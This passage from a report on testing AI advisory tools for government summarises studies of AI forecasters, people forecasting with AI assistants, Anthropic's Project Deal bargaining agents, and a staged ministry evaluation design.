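| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order (%) | Value of top five (%) |
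|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79 | over 83 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67 | 50 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56 | 85 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52 | under 50 |
| Random order | 0 | 50 | 19 |

The paper also gives the best investor's share of correct pairs as 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better. Gemini's lead is clear over the managers (p = 0.001) but less certain over the best investor (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about twenty models, which nobody could have known beforehand. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other ventures, the models ranked in only a moderately similar order (correlation 0.54), so a buyer choosing a model in advance should expect less than Gemini's 0.74.

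The managers ranked the ventures much less accurately than the best investor, but the five they ranked highest raised far more money. Five ventures raised about 88% of all the money, so putting those at the top mattered far more than ordering the failures correctly. But this comparison depends on very few ventures. The largest raised $481,926, about two-fifths of those five ventures' total, and a forecaster who missed it could not have scored above 60%.

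Merging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered accuracy, from a correlation of 0.74 for Gemini alone to 0.67. With 30 ventures, that drop could be due to chance. Giving a weaker ranking as much weight as a stronger one would also be expected to lower accuracy. The investor never saw Gemini's forecasts, and so couldn't correct its mistakes or learn from it, and Csaszar and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out gains from working together. But they warn against using a person as the final filter on a task where the model is already much better, and suggest that people contribute more by framing the question beforehand and acting on the forecast afterwards.

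### People working with an AI forecaster

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised test from November 2023 in which people could question an AI system before forecasting. The 991 participants forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that December. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt based on superforecasters' methods. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot, instructed not to give forecasts.

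People's average error was 24% lower than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% lower with the deliberately bad one, and the difference between the two was not significant. When the researchers asked the assistants directly about the sea crossings, however, the good one's answer was 20% too high and the bad one's was 471% too high. On the number of commercial flights, the good assistant was off by 4% and the bad one by 46%, but the people who used the bad one made smaller errors. Perhaps they ignored its figures and benefited from talking the question through. Testing the assistants alone would have poorly predicted how much each one helped.

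Six questions are too few to settle whether the good assistant helps more than the bad one. Without the question on Bitcoin's computing power, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant difference. The study also doesn't show how people with an assistant compare with people who have no AI, or whether they forecast better than the assistant alone.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people using AI with people working without it and with models working alone, in a small pilot with live questions from Polymarket. The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while the four models averaged 0.055. Ming sorted the 42 people who had AI by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored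 0.317, worse than always saying 50%. The other nine argued with the model and revised their reasoning, and scored 0.038.

The paper focuses mostly on those last nine, but they may have been better forecasters anyway. Ming calls the comparison between styles descriptive for this reason. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136 overall, hardly better than the people without it and much worse than the models alone. Even the best nine did slightly worse than the market price, which was freely available and scored 0.035.

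Larger reviews show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

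Part of that shortfall comes from the method, because picking the better of two noisy results after the fact tends to overstate how good it is. With 50 observations of each, this would account for about 0.08 at most, so most of the shortfall is probably real. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step. But *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier review by the same team, used almost entirely different studies and found a similar shortfall of 0.23.

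*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the earlier review, combining people and AI gained 0.46 when people were better alone and lost 0.54 when the AI was better alone. If forecasting tools have caught up with the best human forecasters, they are well ahead of most officials, and an official who adjusts every forecast by instinct will probably make the forecasts less accurate. Dividing the work may help. Combinations in the 2026 review did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. In a ministry, officials could choose the questions and set the thresholds while the tool estimates the probabilities.

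Using a tool can also change how people judge things without it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI classifier that was right 94% of the time, and then worked alone again. Some saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Others saw corrected probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers. Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. The corrected probabilities matched the classifier's accuracy better, but most were close to 0 or 100%, and novices were already too certain. It is unknown whether this applies to officials and political forecasts, but the result suggests that a ministry that wants its staff to learn from a tool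 may need a different display from one that wants only the best forecast.

### Agents that bargain for real people

Negotiation benchmarks use invented payoffs, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee had a $100 budget and an AI agent, which traded with the other agents without consulting the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

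Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and didn't know which model they had. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying; the median price was $12. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

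Employees rated individual deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

That may be too strong, because 28 people are too few to detect a moderate preference. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be significant. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, as in this sample, a test of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. Still, a ministry shouldn't count on its officials to notice a weak agent. The employees could compare the results of all four runs side by side, which a real customer can't do, and many still chose Haiku's.

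Some of them may have had good reasons. Anthropic calls Opus's results objectively better because of the prices and the number of deals, but people may care more about what they end up with. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which counts as a completed deal. The price advantage also only moves money from one side to the other, and it nearly cancels out when both sides have Opus.

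Anthropic employees who told their AI agents to bargain hard did not clearly get better results. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at the company that makes the models, so a market of competing firms could be much harsher. To find a weak agent, a ministry would have to do as Anthropic did and give different agents the same instructions in parallel runs.

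### A staged test

A ministry could test an advisory tool in three stages and stop as soon as the tool fails. The first stage would test ability with live forecasting benchmarks, consistency checks and, if the tool negotiates, programmed counterparts. These tests require little beyond computing time and an analyst's attention, so the ministry could run them on every product it considers. They can identify tools that forecast worse than a freely available market price or exceed their principal's limits, but they can't show how well a tool forecasts the events the ministry worries about.

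To find that out, the ministry would have the tool forecast its real questions while officials decide without seeing the forecasts, so a bad tool would do no harm. For each decision, officials would write down their own probability, their threshold and what they chose. If the tool and the officials are on the same side of the threshold in 170 of 200 decisions, the tool's value depends on the other 30. The ministry can check whether the tool or the officials were right in those cases and how serious the mistakes were.

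This stage mainly takes officials' time and months of waiting. A program could write and settle the questions cheaply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, 2026) describes one that wrote 1,499 questions, about 96% of them clear and checkable, and settled them months later with about 95% accuracy. That accuracy is too low for questions about rare disasters. If 20 of 1,000 possible disasters happen, a 5% error rate would wrongly record about 49 others as having happened, so staff would have to check every reported disaster.

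The officials' own decisions also hide some outcomes. If they close a bridge because they think it may collapse, nobody learns whether it would have, and the ministry can score only the forecast that was conditional on the option they chose. This stage also can't show how officials would react to the tool's advice, which they might ignore when it is right or follow when it is wrong.

In the last stage, the ministry randomly assigns the tool to some officials and compares their decisions with those of officials who don't have it. The ministry should also keep scoring the tool's own forecasts, because the reviews suggest that officials with the tool may do better than officials without it but worse than the tool alone. Only this stage can show whether the tool improves decisions, and it can also reveal steering.

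Randomly assigning cases gives more data than randomly assigning officials. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes a trial in which small groups forecast sports games, some with an AI agent and some without. Both kinds of group forecast every question, so an unexpected result affected both. But officials who use the tool on some cases may apply what they learn to the others, as the novices did with the blood cells, and this would hide part of the tool's effect. Assigning whole offices avoids this but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

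Researchers can also record people's decisions before and after they see the advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did this with quiz teams, who gave their own answer first and could then keep it, adopt an AI system's answer or think of a new one. In a ministry, this method would identify every decision that changed. Some officials would change their minds on reconsidering even without the advice, so the trial would also need a group that reconsiders without the tool.

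A randomised trial is the most expensive method because it needs so many decisions. Suppose officials take a precaution in half of all cases, at a cost of 10 each time, and 5% of the other cases lead to a loss of 100. The average cost is 7.5 per decision. To reliably detect a tool that reduces this by 1, a trial would need about 3,800 decisions in each group, because a few large losses make the costs vary so much. A food-safety agency that schedules thousands of inspections a year could run such a trial, but a cabinet makes too few decisions. Traders also get results quickly, and a founder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts.

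When outcomes are rare or slow, researchers often measure the quality of people's written work or their opinion of the tool instead. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) randomly assigned 388 employees of the retailer Gap to different ways of working with AI, then had a language model grade their documents and asked them about the experience. A ministry could get such results within a day, but a well-written briefing can recommend the wrong policy, and Project Deal suggests that satisfied users may be getting poor service. Testing people on invented crises with known best answers would be better, provided the designers understand what makes the real decisions hard.

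A government might decide whether to go to war once in a decade, so no trial will ever include enough of those decisions to show whether the tool improves them. A government would have to assume that officials who use the tool well on inspections will also use it well in a crisis. That is a big assumption, because inspectors can compare a forecast with thousands of past cases and soon find out when the tool is wrong. Officials in a crisis have few comparable cases and may not learn for years whether the advice was good.
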